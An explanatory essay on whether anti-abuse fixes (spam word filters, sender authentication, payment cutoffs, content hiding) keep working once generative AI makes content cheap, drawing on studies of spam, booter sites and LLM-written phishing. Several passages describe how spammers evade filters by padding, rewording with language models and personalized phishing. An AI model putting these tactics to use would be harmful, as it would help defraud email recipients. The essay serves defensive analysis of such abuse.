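# Do platform safety fixes survive the next content generation technology? From email spam to AI misuse

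## What it takes for a fix to outlast the technology it was built for

Email services, search engines, video sites and social networks let strangers reach large audiences at little cost, and some use them to defraud, deceive or disturb people. Since the 1990s, the companies that run these platforms have responded with filters, ranking changes, identity checks, payment rules and account bans, and legislatures have passed laws. These measures are all *safety fixes*, as are the safeguards AI developers build around their models to prevent misuse. Many worked well at first. But content kept getting cheaper to make as production moved from hired writers to templates and then to generative AI (software that produces text, images, audio or video), and similar harms returned.

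Hired writers, templates and generative AI are all *content generation technologies*, and the question is why some fixes survive the arrival of a new one while others need replacing. A fix *generalizes* if it keeps working, without redesign, on harmful content made in a way its designers had never seen. There is some truth in the claim that fixes aimed at how content looks eventually stop working while fixes aimed at what makes abuse profitable last, but the claim is too vague to check against history and wrong in places.

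### What a fix looks at, and how people get around it

A shop guard who watches for hooded sweatshirts is relying on a *surface feature*, and a thief can change clothes and steal just as much. Online, the surface feature might be a word in an email, an exact copy of an image, or a sign that a machine wrote the text. The *mechanism* is whatever makes the harm possible or profitable. A bicycle thief needs a buyer, so a town that requires second-hand dealers to check frame numbers targets the mechanism of bicycle theft, whatever the thief wears. On platforms, the mechanism may be payment, reach, sender identity or access to a tool.

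A driver who brakes for a speed camera and accelerates once past it is practising *evasion*: the road and the camera are the same, and the speeding goes on. *Displacement* is a move to another platform, method, target or line of business. Payment cards supply a familiar case. Banks put chips on cards because criminals were copying the magnetic stripes, and researchers at the Kansas City Fed, a regional arm of the US central bank, report that in many countries fraud on purchases made without the card present rose significantly straight afterwards. In Britain, according to the trade site Credit Connect's *Chip and PIN hits 20 year milestone*, losses to counterfeit cards have fallen by 95% in twenty years, while thieves took £215 million through remote purchase fraud in the first half of 2025 alone. (Online shopping grew enormously over the same twenty years, so displacement cannot account for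 all of that sum.)

In the United States, by contrast, the Kansas City Fed found no significant jump in card-not-present fraud right after chip cards arrived. It suggests that one reason is that the cards kept their magnetic stripes, so criminals could keep skimming them and had little incentive to switch.

### The scarce-resource test

Every fix depends on a *scarce resource*, something an abuser cannot easily replace, such as the effort of writing, a bank account, or an email address that other servers trust. In every case, from spam to AI misuse, the fix should fail if the new technology makes that resource easy to replace. Otherwise it should hold, at least against that technology.

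This applies both to fixes aimed at surface features and to fixes aimed at mechanisms. A filter that looks for clumsy, misspelled sales talk checks only surface features, yet it could work for years if abusers had to pay fluent writers by the hour to get past it. It would stop working once a program could write fluently for almost nothing. A fix aimed at a mechanism can also fail if abusers find a cheap substitute for what it took away.

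Anyone testing this theory has to decide whether a fix targeted the mechanism or a surface feature before looking at how it turned out, because almost any fix fits both descriptions. A rule that blocks an account after a hundred messages in an hour restricts reach, which sounds like a mechanism, but it also checks for a number that a spammer can stay under, which sounds like a surface feature. Someone who waits for the outcome before choosing will say that the rule "targeted the mechanism" if it worked and that it "only targeted a surface feature" if it did not. "Targeted the mechanism" then means only "it worked", and no historical case could count against the theory. The classification therefore has to rest on facts that were available when the fix was introduced: what it checked, what an abuser would have had to buy or do to pass, and how much money or effort that took at the time. This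 works imperfectly for old cases, since everybody already knows how they ended. Cases whose outcome is still open, such as some of the safeguards on AI models, are a fairer test.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a publisher commissions articles at $15 each, hoping that they will rank in a search engine. An article that ranks earns $20 in advertising, for a profit of $5. If the search engine then demotes such pages, halving the expected revenue to $10, the publisher expects to lose $5 on each article and stops commissioning them.

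If the cost of an article falls to 5 cents, the same demotion leaves $10 of expected revenue and a profit of $9.95, nearly twice what the old publisher made before any demotion.

| Illustrative result per article | Article costs $15 | Article costs 5 cents |
|---|---|---|
| No fix, article ranks | $5 profit | $19.95 profit |
| Demotion halves expected revenue | $5 loss | $9.95 profit |
| Share of articles that must rank to break even | 3 in 4 | 1 in 400 |
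| No advertising payment for an identified page | $15 loss | 5 cents loss |

The break-even row shows that the search engine had to cut the first publisher's revenue by a little over a quarter to put it out of business, but would have to cut the second's by more than 99.75%. Demotion relied on the cost of writing, which has almost disappeared.

Cutting off advertising payments stops both publishers, because neither earns anything however cheap the article was. But this works only on pages that the advertising company correctly identifies. If it finds 95 of every 100 pages, the average page still brings in $1, and the cheap publisher keeps 95 cents of it. Raising the detection rate usually causes more *false positives*, honest pages that lose their income by mistake. A payment rule that relies on surface features to identify bad pages therefore has the same weakness as those features.

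The result changes if the penalty falls on something the publisher has to replace. Suppose a closed advertising account costs $100 to replace, and the company closes it after ten pages. That adds $10 to the cost of each page, which turns the $9.95 profit left after the demotion into a loss of 5 cents. If the company takes a hundred pages to notice, the closure adds only $1 a page, and the publisher still makes $8.95 on each. Cheap content makes this worse, because a publisher with a text generator can put out a hundred pages in a morning.

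### The filter as a player in a game

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), a computer science paper, applies a version of this reasoning to spam. It treats filtering as a game between a filter and an adversary who can change messages only at some loss. The paper starts by pointing out that standard methods assume the data do not react to the filter, although spammers do, and that the only remedy then in use was to keep rebuilding filters by hand.

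The game uses a simple filter called naive Bayes. Each word raises or lowers a message's score depending on how much more or less often it appears in spam than in legitimate mail, and the filter blocks any message whose score passes a threshold. The adversary looks for the set of changes that would bring the score below the threshold with the smallest loss to itself. If it would lose less by making those changes than it would gain from getting the message through, it makes them. Otherwise it sends the message unchanged, and the filter blocks it.

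From this follows a condition under which the adversary gives up:

(largest score reduction per unit of cost) < (distance above the threshold) ÷ (gain from getting through)

Suppose a message scores 10 points over the blocking threshold and getting through is worth 20. Disguising it is worthwhile only if some available change removes at least half a point per unit of cost. A technology that makes every change ten times cheaper lowers that requirement to a twentieth of a point per unit of the original cost, so many more messages become worth disguising. This is the scarce-resource test in algebra. The defender can make changes more expensive or success less valuable, but a new way of writing makes changes cheaper.

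A filter can fail abruptly once spammers adapt to it. Dalvi and colleagues tested a plain filter on 2,412 honest messages and 481 spam messages, and it missed 94 of the spam. They then let an adversary add words to the spam, with a penalty of one point per word and a reward of 20 points for each message that got through. The filter missed all 481. Next they built a filter that estimates the probability that a spammer started with a more obvious spam message and disguised it as the incoming text with the smallest possible penalty. Against the same attack, this filter missed 93 spam messages and blocked no honest mail. When the adversary could instead replace words with synonyms, the plain filter missed 408 spam messages and the adversary-aware filter missed 164.

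That recovery is impressive, but it depends on generous assumptions. Each side knows what the other gains and loses from each move, and the spammer believes that the filter does not anticipate evasion. Dalvi and colleagues accept that complete knowledge is unlikely in practice, though they think rough guesses are plausible. The adversary-aware filter also needs to know how much effort or money each change to a message takes. If a spammer can rewrite an entire message for free, the game offers no assurance that a filter tuned to earlier conditions will cope. Even when those conditions stayed fixed, repeated play never settled into a stable outcome. Spammers adopted innocent-looking words, the filter began treating them as signs of spam, spammers dropped them, and the words stopped indicating spam.

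### Does abuse just move somewhere else?

In the game, the adversary can only disguise the message or lose it, but real offenders can also leave. Criminologists have studied this for decades. *Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, lists five ways crime can shift: in time, place, target, tactics or type of offence. It also describes the opposite effect, *diffusion of benefits*, in which crime falls in places or at times that a measure did not cover.

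The standard count comes from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), which reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder to commit in a particular setting. Many of the evaluations looked for more than one kind of shift, which gave 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. *The Evidence on Displacement*, from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, reports that the rate of displacement ranged from 22% for changes of tactics to 36% for changes of time. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime tended to move to a new place than was prevented.

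These percentages are less certain than they look, because the reviewers recorded whether the evidence was "consistent with" a shift, and Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A* warns that many of the underlying studies had designs too weak for a confident answer. A later review, CREST Research's *The Unintended Consequences of Crime Prevention Measures*, covered studies published up to March 2021 and found some displacement in 38 of 69 studies, or 55%, and some diffusion in 30 of 33. Much of the gap between the reviews is probably due to counting studies instead of observations. If a study looks for five kinds of displacement and finds one, the rate is 20% by observation and 100% by study. The newer review also included police patrols, which Guerette and Bowers largely left out. Both reviews contradict the popular belief that crime always moves elsewhere.

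This evidence applies less well to people who abuse platforms for money. Burglars stay put mostly because they know certain streets, have certain skills, and need time to scout new territory. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that career criminals and people who offend for money are the most likely to move, and that a switch to something like internet fraud may never show up in the data. Spammers usually fit both descriptions, and they can switch platforms with little effort. The burglary figures are therefore better treated as a minimum for how often spammers will move than as an estimate.

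Websites that sell attacks are a closer comparison. For a few dollars a month, these "booters" flood a victim's connection with traffic until it stops responding. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) studies an international police operation that seized 49 booter domains in December 2022 and 13 more in May 2023. Over half of the first-wave sites came back, typically within a day, and all of the second-wave sites came back, typically within two. Operators evidently found web addresses easier to replace than customers, since the returning sites drew 80–90% less traffic than before. Even so, the first wave cut attacks worldwide by only 20–40%, the second did very little, and the overall effect lasted about six weeks at most. The paper also reports that PayPal closed booters' accounts in 2017, which hurt their revenue until they switched to cryptocurrency, so operators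 found a substitute even when the fix targeted a clear mechanism like payment.

### Hiding content from people who are not paid for it

Many platforms show offensive material to fewer people instead of deleting it or punishing the people who post it. Grüning and Katsaros (2026), in *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior*, tested a filter that does this in two randomized trials on Nextdoor, a network where people talk with their neighbours under their real names. Each trial covered 100,000 users, half of whom had the filter.

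In the 2022 trial, the filter hid a comment only after another member had reported it and a model had classified it as likely to break the rules. By then most people had seen it, and views of offensive comments fell by 12%. The trial that began in November 2023 used Perspective, a Google tool that scores text for toxicity, to check posts and comments as soon as they appeared. Views of offensive posts fell by 95%. In both trials, members visited and wrote as much as before, and produced as much offensive content. The trials were large enough to detect very small effects, so a shortage of data does not explain these null results.

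On the supply of abuse, the trials show only that people who see less rudeness do not become less rude. They randomized what a member saw, not who saw that member's own posts, and authors received no notice that the filter had hidden anything. The trials therefore did not test whether authors change when they lose their audience. On that question, Grüning and Katsaros point to an earlier study on Facebook, in which removing a comment and telling its author reduced later offences while silent filtering did not.

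An angry neighbour also earns nothing per view. Someone who publishes for advertising money would notice a 95% fall in views at once, and would either quit or look for a way round it. In the illustrative example above, a cut of that size leaves the publisher who pays $15 an article with a loss, while the one who pays 5 cents still makes 95 cents of profit. The Nextdoor result is good evidence that hiding content protects viewers, but it is almost no help in predicting how a profit-seeker would respond.

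### What generative AI makes cheap, and for whom

*How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (Kelley, Rousso-Schindler et al., 2026) draws on workshops with 43 specialists in child safety, elections, harassment, scams and violent extremism. Each field had one six-hour workshop between March 2024 and January 2025. Participants in every field said that generative AI lets attackers work faster and at greater volume, with less skill. Chatbots let a romance scammer supervise a great many conversations from a dashboard instead of keeping up a few by hand. Faking a picture of a schoolteacher used to take Photoshop, expertise and time. Attackers can also write in languages they do not speak, which lets them reach new victims.

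Generative AI also saves defenders work. The specialists hoped to use the same models to screen content in languages for which platforms have few moderators, to spare staff the worst images, and to trace the accounts and payments behind a scam. Their views on whether these gains would offset the attackers' gains differed by field. The scam specialists already used automated tools against automated opponents and expected the uneasy balance to continue. In child safety, where platforms compare uploads with lists of known images, participants expected new images to overwhelm the lists. Election specialists thought they had already been losing before generative AI arrived. The scarce-resource test should therefore also cover whether the technology reduced the defender's work as much as the attacker's. Kelley and colleagues see a standing disadvantage for defenders, who have to cover every approach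 while an attacker needs only one that works.

According to one child-safety specialist, the abusive images then in circulation came mostly from diffusion models, one type of image generator, and platforms had built their detectors for that type. The specialist feared that those detectors would need rebuilding when a different type took over.

These are expectations, not measurements. Each field had one group of eight to ten people, who met in Google offices after being invited by a mostly Google research team. Kelley and colleagues describe the results as a snapshot. The workshops are better evidence of which costs fell than of how much harm followed.

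### Two problems with the evidence

A fix that fails produces victims, headlines and eventually academic papers, while one that succeeds leaves little to report, and after a few years people forget there was ever a problem. Researchers then study the cases that are already well known. In *The Big Ban Theory*, Cerulli, Cima and colleagues (2026) assembled data on 25 moderation actions on Reddit, one of the broadest collections of its kind, and chose them largely because earlier studies had analysed them repeatedly or singled them out as important. Companies, by contrast, advertise their successes, mostly in blog posts and interviews that give few experimental details, as Grüning and Katsaros observe. Because of these two biases, a list of famous cases can show how fixes fail, and whether the scarce resource predicted the failure, but not how often they fail.

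The other problem is that platforms count what they catch. Suppose a filter faces 100 abusive posts and removes 90. A new technology then raises the number of abusive posts to 1,000, and the filter removes 300. Its catch rate has fallen from 90% to 30%, and the number of posts it misses has risen from 10 to 700, yet the company can truthfully announce that removals have more than tripled. Public records seldom help outsiders detect such a decline. The European Union requires large platforms to log their moderation decisions in an open database, but, as Cerulli and colleagues point out, the entries omit the content and what happened before and after.

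Measuring the abuse that a fix misses requires data from a source the fix does not control. Dalvi and colleagues could count their filter's misses because they knew in advance which 481 messages were spam. Vu and colleagues compared attack records from academic sensors and a security company with the booters' own published totals, and trusted the six-week figure because all the sources were consistent. They could make this comparison because a flood of traffic registers on equipment that belongs to neither the attackers nor the police, whereas a machine-written article that passes for honest work usually leaves no such trace.

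## Email spam: word filters, sender checks and payment

Sending an email costs almost nothing, and the recipient bears most of that cost. By the early 2000s, people selling pills, mortgages and pornography were emailing millions of strangers at a time and could profit even if hardly anyone replied. Email services, banks and brand owners have since tried three kinds of fix. Filters score the words of a message. Sender checks establish which domain (the part of an address after the @) a message really came from. Payment interventions close the bank account that collects buyers' money.

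### Scoring the words

In *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham argued that the spammer's weak point was the message itself. He wrote that spammers had found a way around every other barrier but still had to deliver a sales pitch, so software that recognized the pitch would stop them. Graham had first spent about six months writing rules by hand. A rule that looked only for the word "click" caught 79.7% of the spam in his collection but also flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. The last few percent of spam were much harder to catch, and as he tightened the rules, they flagged more legitimate mail.

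So Graham wrote a program that derived its rules from the mail itself. It counted how often each word appeared in about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It also counted fragments of the headers, the technical lines that record a message's route. A word's score is its rate in spam divided by the sum of its rates in spam and in legitimate mail. Graham doubled the legitimate count to make the filter less likely to block real messages. If a word occurs 200 times in the spam and 10 times in the legitimate mail, its spam rate is 0.05 per message and its doubled legitimate rate is 0.005, so it scores 0.05 ÷ 0.055, or about 0.91. Graham limited scores to between 0.01 and 0.99 and gave words the program had not seen before a score of 0.4.

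When a new message arrives, the filter picks the fifteen words whose scores lie furthest from a neutral 0.5 and combines them:

P(spam) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) ÷ [(p₁ × p₂ × … × p₁₅) + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₁₅)]

A message that scores above 0.9 counts as spam. The formula treats each word as a separate piece of evidence. In betting terms, a score of 0.99 means odds of 99 to 1 that the message is spam, and each further word multiplies the odds. In Graham's mail, "sex" scored 0.97 and "sexy" scored 0.99. The table starts with those two words, then adds three innocent words with invented scores.

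| Words counted so far | Odds of spam | Probability of spam |
|---|---|---|
| "sex" (0.97) | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| and "sexy" (0.99) | 3,201 to 1 | 99.97% |
| and an innocent word (0.01) | 32 to 1 | 97% |
| and another (0.05) | 1.7 to 1 | 63% |
| and another (0.05) | 0.09 to 1 | 8% |

Two innocent words are enough to bring the message under the threshold. This is how an honest email that mentions sex reaches its reader, but a spammer who knew the right innocent words could add them to get past the filter.

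Spammers had difficulty knowing which words would get past a particular person's filter. Graham got plenty of legitimate mail about the programming language Lisp and no spam that mentioned it, so "Lisp" worked almost as a password for reaching him, but it would not have helped a spammer reach a dentist. On his own mail, he reported missing fewer than 5 spams in 1,000, with no false positives. This test made the filter look better than it would for most people because, as the historian Finn Brunton points out in *Spam* (2013), Graham had an unusually distinctive vocabulary and maintained his filter carefully, while most people take less care and get mail that sounds more like advertising.

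Graham expected filters to make spam unprofitable as well as keep it out of inboxes. Spam drew at best 15 responses per million messages, against 3,000 per million for a mail-order catalogue, and it was profitable only because sending it cost almost nothing. If filters forced spammers to write something as bland as "thought you should check out the following", even fewer people would respond, and eventually, Graham predicted, "the spammers will actually stop sending it".

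### What the spammers did about it

A year later, *So Far, So Good* (Graham, 2003) reviewed the tricks spammers had tried. Graham's filter was still catching over 99.7% of his spam. Adding random dictionary words did not help the spammers, because such words are about as likely to appear in honest mail as in spam. Passages from books resembled neither spam nor Graham's usual mail. Misspellings made spam easier to detect. "Viagra" scored 0.9848 in his filter, while "V1agra" scored 0.9998 because no honest correspondent writes it that way.

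Only rewriting the pitch in less spammy language seemed likely to work, and Graham thought it would take too much labour. A mortgage spammer would have to do without "mortgage", "refinance" and "lenders", and also without every euphemism that earlier mortgage spammers had used up. Spamming software could insert random words or break up spellings, but it could not rewrite a pitch. "It would take AI to do that," he wrote. In the terms of the scarce-resource test, he had named what his filter relied on almost twenty years before it became cheap. (He also had a second line of defence. The filter scored headers along with text, and he guessed that spammers would find those even harder to disguise.)

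For the time being, spammers kept their pitches but replaced the random words in their messages with excerpts from literature. Brunton explains that most dictionary words are so rare that a filter has hardly any data on them, whereas stories contain everyday language in its natural proportions, and thousands of them are free online as plain text. One 45-word message he analyzed contained pieces of Arthur Conan Doyle's *The Lost World*, a George MacDonald fairy tale, a translated Malay epic and Sinclair Lewis's *Main Street*. Deleting such a message without reporting it trained the filter to accept more of them, while reporting it as spam raised the scores of ordinary words such as "laughed", which made honest mail more likely to be marked as spam.

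It is hard to say how well adding words to spam worked. In a simulation by Dalvi and colleagues, it got every message past a plain filter, but Graham saw real spammers fail with much the same trick. The simulated spammers knew the filter's scores, which real spammers had to guess.

Spammers padded messages to evade filters, but the bigger change was that they moved into other lines of business. By Brunton's account, filters made legitimate-sounding sales pitches unworkable, and the spammers who stayed were criminals who didn't need to write like advertisers. Because fewer messages got through, each success had to bring in more. A sale had earned a spammer perhaps $5 or $10, while phishing (tricking people into giving up passwords or card details) could bring in thousands. Spammers also found a cheaper way to send email, using networks of hijacked computers called botnets. Graham had assumed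 that they were already sending as much as they could. Brunton writes as a historian and does not count how many sellers quit or turned to fraud, and he partly credits new laws with driving the sellers out.

### Following the money

Many people still sold goods through spam. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced what happened after someone clicked on an advertisement for pills, fake luxury goods or counterfeit software. They collected nearly a billion spam-advertised links between August and October 2010, from anti-spam companies and captured copies of botnet software, and visited the sites with automated browsers. Behind 69,002 domains they found only 45 "affiliate programs". These businesses run the shop, take the payment, ship the goods and pay spammers a commission, typically 30–50% of the sale.

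A single order could involve six countries. One Viagra advertisement led to a domain registered through a Russian company, with a name server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was hosted in Turkey, the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan, and ten days later a parcel arrived from Chennai, India.

To identify the banks, the team attempted 120 purchases with prepaid Visa cards, of which 76 received authorization, and obtained the transaction records from the cards' issuer. Just 13 banks had taken the money. Three of them provided payment services for over 95% of the spam-advertised goods in the study. That percentage measures spam sent, not money earned, and it assumes that all of a program's sites used the bank that the team's own purchases had revealed. (The purchases supported this, with two small exceptions.)

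Banks are a good target because they are hard to replace as well as few in number. Domain sales were also concentrated, with a single registrar (a company that sells domain names) accounting for almost 40% of the spam-advertised domains, but a spammer who loses a domain can buy another for under a dollar. Opening a merchant account, which a shop needs before it can accept cards, takes days or weeks of checks by the bank and the card network. When Levchenko and colleagues kept making purchases for another four months, several programs changed banks, but the team saw only one new bank. They proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to a list of banks. Investigators could update the list through test purchases faster than merchants could find new banks.

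Visa and brand owners soon tried something close to that. In June 2011 Visa tightened its rules on online pharmacies and counterfeits, and later that year brand owners began making test purchases and reporting the merchant accounts that received their payments. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 25 pharmacy programs and 15 software programs through 676 attempted orders over two years. When a merchant account stopped appearing in their records, they checked what happened to their next order from the same program.

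| Accounts that stopped appearing | Next order through same bank | Through a new bank | No successful order |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, no complaint (185) | 67 (36%) | 84 (45%) | 34 (18%) |
| All, after complaint (48) | 5 (10%) | 33 (69%) | 10 (21%) |
| Software, no complaint (44) | 18 (41%) | 18 (41%) | 8 (18%) |
| Software, after complaint (16) | 2 (13%) | 8 (50%) | 6 (38%) |
| Pharmacy, no complaint (141) | 49 (35%) | 66 (47%) | 26 (18%) |
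| Pharmacy, after complaint (32) | 3 (9%) | 25 (78%) | 4 (13%) |

Merchants who drew complaints usually had to find another bank. It is much less clear whether they went out of business more often, since 21% and 18% are nearly the same. But the table understates the effect of complaints, because it includes only accounts that had already disappeared. After a complaint, all but a few accounts disappeared within 30 days. The merchant then lost sales while it looked for another bank, and probably also lost its "holdback", a share of revenue that banks keep for months in case customers demand refunds. The holdback could exceed $1 million.

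For software, six of the 16 accounts that drew complaints led to no further successful order. At the rate for accounts without complaints, about three would have done so, and the difference could easily be due to chance. The sellers' own messages are better evidence. One program told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another, and a forum user wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era" (OEM was the trade's name for counterfeit software). McCoy and colleagues credit the persistence of one large software company, which pursued every program and then every new account the programs opened, so that even a bank that specialized in risky clients had no reason to take them on.

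The pharmacies survived better. Complaints against them were less comprehensive, and their trade was larger and more profitable. Four of their 32 accounts ended with no successful order. At the rate seen without complaints, about six would have, but a difference of two accounts is too small to mean much.

Some merchants responded by screening customers to keep investigators out, and some by dropping the products of any company that complained. Pharmacies offered generic drugs in place of brand names, and many disguised their transactions as some other kind of trade. The share of pharmacy payments carrying the wrong business code rose from about a tenth in 2010 to nearly 70% in the last two months of the study. Screening could also block sales, and when one pharmacy program demanded photo identification from new customers, an affiliate complained that only about 10% of his orders were going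 through. It makes the data harder to interpret too, because a refused order may mean that the merchant had recognized the researchers, not that it had lost its bank.

Software sellers also tried PayPal and Bitcoin, by all accounts without success. The attack-for-hire sites that lost PayPal later switched to cryptocurrency, so sellers may find it easier to do without a card account today than in 2012, at least when their customers know how to pay in cryptocurrency.

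### Checking the sender

The "From" line of an email is as easy to fake as the return address on an envelope. Three standards deal with this, including SPF (Sender Policy Framework) and DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail). Under SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail, and the receiving service checks whether a message came from one of them. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature, which the receiver checks against a key the domain's owner has published.

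A message can pass both checks and still deceive, because a fraudster can send it from his own server, sign it for his own domain, and put a bank's address in the "From" line that the reader sees. DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) addresses this by requiring the domain in that line to match a domain that passed SPF or DKIM. It also lets the domain's owner publish an instruction to deliver mail that fails, set it aside as suspicious, or reject it.

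All three standards were more than a decade old when Google made them compulsory for bulk mail. Since February 2024, anyone who sends 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail addresses has had to use them, offer one-click unsubscribing, and keep the share of messages reported as spam below 0.3%. Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65%, and that the reduction for 2024 was 265 billion messages.

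That is an enormous number of messages, but it does not measure spam. Suppose Gmail receives 1,000 unauthenticated messages, 700 from shops, schools and clubs, and 300 from spammers. The shops, schools and clubs then set up authentication, and the spammers register their own domains and sign 250 of their 300 messages. Unauthenticated mail falls by 95%, from 1,000 messages to 50, but recipients get as much spam as before.

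Spammers can sign their messages, since the standards verify which domain sent a message, not whether its owner is honest. When Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, generated phishing emails to test filters, they allowed only invented or look-alike domains because they assumed SPF would flag the genuine ones. Real fraudsters can do the same by buying a domain.

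Authentication does give an email service a reliable name to attach complaints to. The 0.3% limit then matters, because a spammer who signs his mail builds up a bad record under his own domain. He can buy another domain, but it will have no record, and a sudden flood of mail from an unknown domain looks suspicious. He therefore needs a domain with a good history, which is harder to get. One way is to break into an employee's account and send mail from the employer's domain.

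### When software could rewrite the pitch

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave spammers the software that Graham had thought they would need. In a study presented at the 2025 Internet Measurement Conference, researchers at Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda analysed unsolicited and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. They estimated that by April 2025 language models were writing at least 51% of the spam. The figure was 14% for business email compromise, in which a fraudster typically asks a senior employee for a wire transfer.

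Nobody can know for certain whether a person or a machine wrote a given email. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) therefore estimates its detectors' false alarm rate by assuming that people wrote the emails sent before ChatGPT came out. If a detector flags one of those emails as machine-written, it is probably wrong. A detector that flags, for example, 1% of the old mail and 30% of the new is detecting a change in the mail. The method also assumes that human spammers wrote in much the same way in 2025 as in 2022, which seems reasonable over three years but will become less so with time.

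A bigger limitation is that the sample contained only messages that Barracuda had already detected as spam or attacks. If machine-written spam gets past filters more often than human-written spam, its true share is higher than 51%, and this sample can't be used to estimate how much higher. Wei Hao, the lead author, told Wang (2025), in *AI Now Powers Over Half of Spam Emails, Columbia Engineering Research Finds*, that better writing makes spam harder to detect. He may well be right, but a sample of only detected spam is not suited to testing this.

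Machine-written messages were more formal than human-written ones and had fewer grammatical errors, but they pressed the reader to hurry about as much. Attackers apparently used the models to improve their writing, not to change their tactics. Some messages were reworded versions of a single message, which suggested to Barracuda that spammers were testing which wording got past filters and drew more clicks.

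Easier rewriting with AI has not produced an obvious surge in spam. According to Kaspersky, another security company, spam fell from about 85% of email traffic in 2009 to about 46% in 2021, before ChatGPT, and stood at 44.99% in 2025. The payment campaign of 2011 and 2012 and the shutdown of several large botnets both happened during the years of decline, and these totals cannot separate their effects. Phishing counts have also fallen. The Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, counted about 1.6 million attacks in the first quarter of 2023 and 1.1 million in the second quarter of 2025. All of these figures include only abuse that somebody recognized, and Kaspersky's percentage also falls whenever people send more legitimate mail. They are good evidence that recognizable spam has not surged, but they may miss subtler abuse.

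### Filters against reworded mail

Experiments give more direct evidence, because the researchers know which messages are spam. Josten and Weis (2024), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of Bayesian Spam Filters in Detecting LLM-modified Spam Mails*, tested SpamAssassin, a widely used free filter with a Bayesian component based on the kind of reasoning Graham made popular. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite old spam that the filter had caught to sound less aggressive and less like spam, keeping the links. They ran the test once with the original headers and once with only the most basic ones.

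The filter let through 101 of 137 reworded messages (73.7%) with the headers stripped, and 107 of 1,135 (9.4%) with the original headers in place. Swapping individual spammy words for milder ones, which spamware could do in 2003, got past the filter at most 0.4% of the time. Rewriting cost 0.17 cents per message, and a spammer can send each message to thousands of people.

Josten and Weis report the 73.7% figure in their summary, but the 9.4% is closer to what would happen on a mail server, since real email arrives with headers. The header-stripped test is also odd because SpamAssassin missed 91% of that spam before any rewording, so the 137 messages are what remained of a small and unusual group. The spam was almost 20 years old, and the filter ran with its default settings. Still, the comparison supports Graham's guess about headers rather well.

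Commercial filters have also done badly. *Next-Generation Phishing* (2024) compared detectors on ordinary and reworded phishing mail. According to Toth and colleagues, the rewording substantially reduced the accuracy of Gmail's filter, SpamAssassin and the commercial product Proofpoint. *Evaluating spam filters and Stylometric Detection of AI-generated phishing emails* describes a test in which Teesside University researchers sent 63 phishing emails written by GPT-4o to the three largest webmail services. Outlook let 96% through and Gmail 86%. Yahoo blocked 90%, but it also sent 58–66% of legitimate machine-written messages to the spam folder, so much of its success may have come from filtering out machine-written style. That approach will misfile more legitimate mail as more honest people write with the same software. The test was also too small to reproduce the volume of mail that helps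 filters detect a real campaign.

Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) reported more encouraging results in *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*. They trained conventional detectors after correcting spelling and splitting run-together words, and reported that the detectors performed well on phishing written by ChatGPT and Llama. They trained on phishing from 2005 to 2014 and tested on phishing from 2015 onwards, which is a sensible way to check whether a detector still works on newer phishing. But all of their legitimate emails came from employees of one company, Enron, between 1997 and 2002, so a detector could do well on this data by learning to recognize Enron emails.

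Language models can also filter email. Toth and colleagues took 3,300 real emails, generated six reworded versions of each, and had two models, Qwen-2.5-72B and Gemini-3.1-Pro, sort all 23,100 into phishing, spam and valid mail. On phishing, the models scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on a scale where 1 means no misses and no false alarms. Rewording lowered Qwen's accuracy and slightly raised Gemini's. Both models did badly on ordinary spam. Qwen recognized 25% of it and Gemini 29%, and these figures fell to 19% and 25% when the models were also given the sender, links and attachments.

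The models passed most of that spam as valid mail, because an unwanted advertisement can contain exactly the same words as a welcome one and differ only in whether the recipient asked for it. Phishing gives a filter something more definite to detect, since even a politely worded message has to get the reader to open the attachment or enter the password. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false positives.

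### What a spammer still has to buy

Graham's word counts no longer work as a fix on their own now that spammers have language models. The filter depended on rewording being too much trouble, and rewording a message now costs a fraction of a cent. The tests are a little unfair to him because they froze the filter, whereas he meant his to keep learning from every message its owner threw away. But that learning helps less when spammers can change their wording every day. *PiMRef* (2025) argues that phishing detectors in general have the same problem, because they learn the features of past attacks, which attackers can always change at lower cost. Graham's broader idea, that spammers cannot avoid delivering their message, has held up better than his method, since models that can work out what a sender is asking for still catch most phishing. But using them means redesigning the filter, and running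 a large language model over every incoming email costs the defender far more than counting words.

Of the three fixes, the payment fix is the most likely to have held. Spammers can't use a text generator to get a merchant account or replace a lost holdback, and machine-written spam doesn't make banks any more willing to take the risk. This is a prediction based on what the fix relied on, not an observed result, because McCoy and colleagues stopped measuring ten years before ChatGPT. The fix also needed somebody to keep complaining, and it only ever applied to spammers who sell things by card, which excludes phishers because they never open a merchant account.

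Sender checks still do their narrow job. A language model cannot sign mail with a bank's private key, so a properly protected domain is as hard to forge as it was in 2021. Registering a look-alike domain was cheap long before language models, but the messages sent from it can now be more convincing. In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, a program searched the web for information about 7,700 people and used it to write each of them a personalized email. These emails drew almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing, and it made no difference whether a person or a model had written the generic version. The gain came from researching each victim, which used to take a fraudster's time and which a program can now do for very little money.

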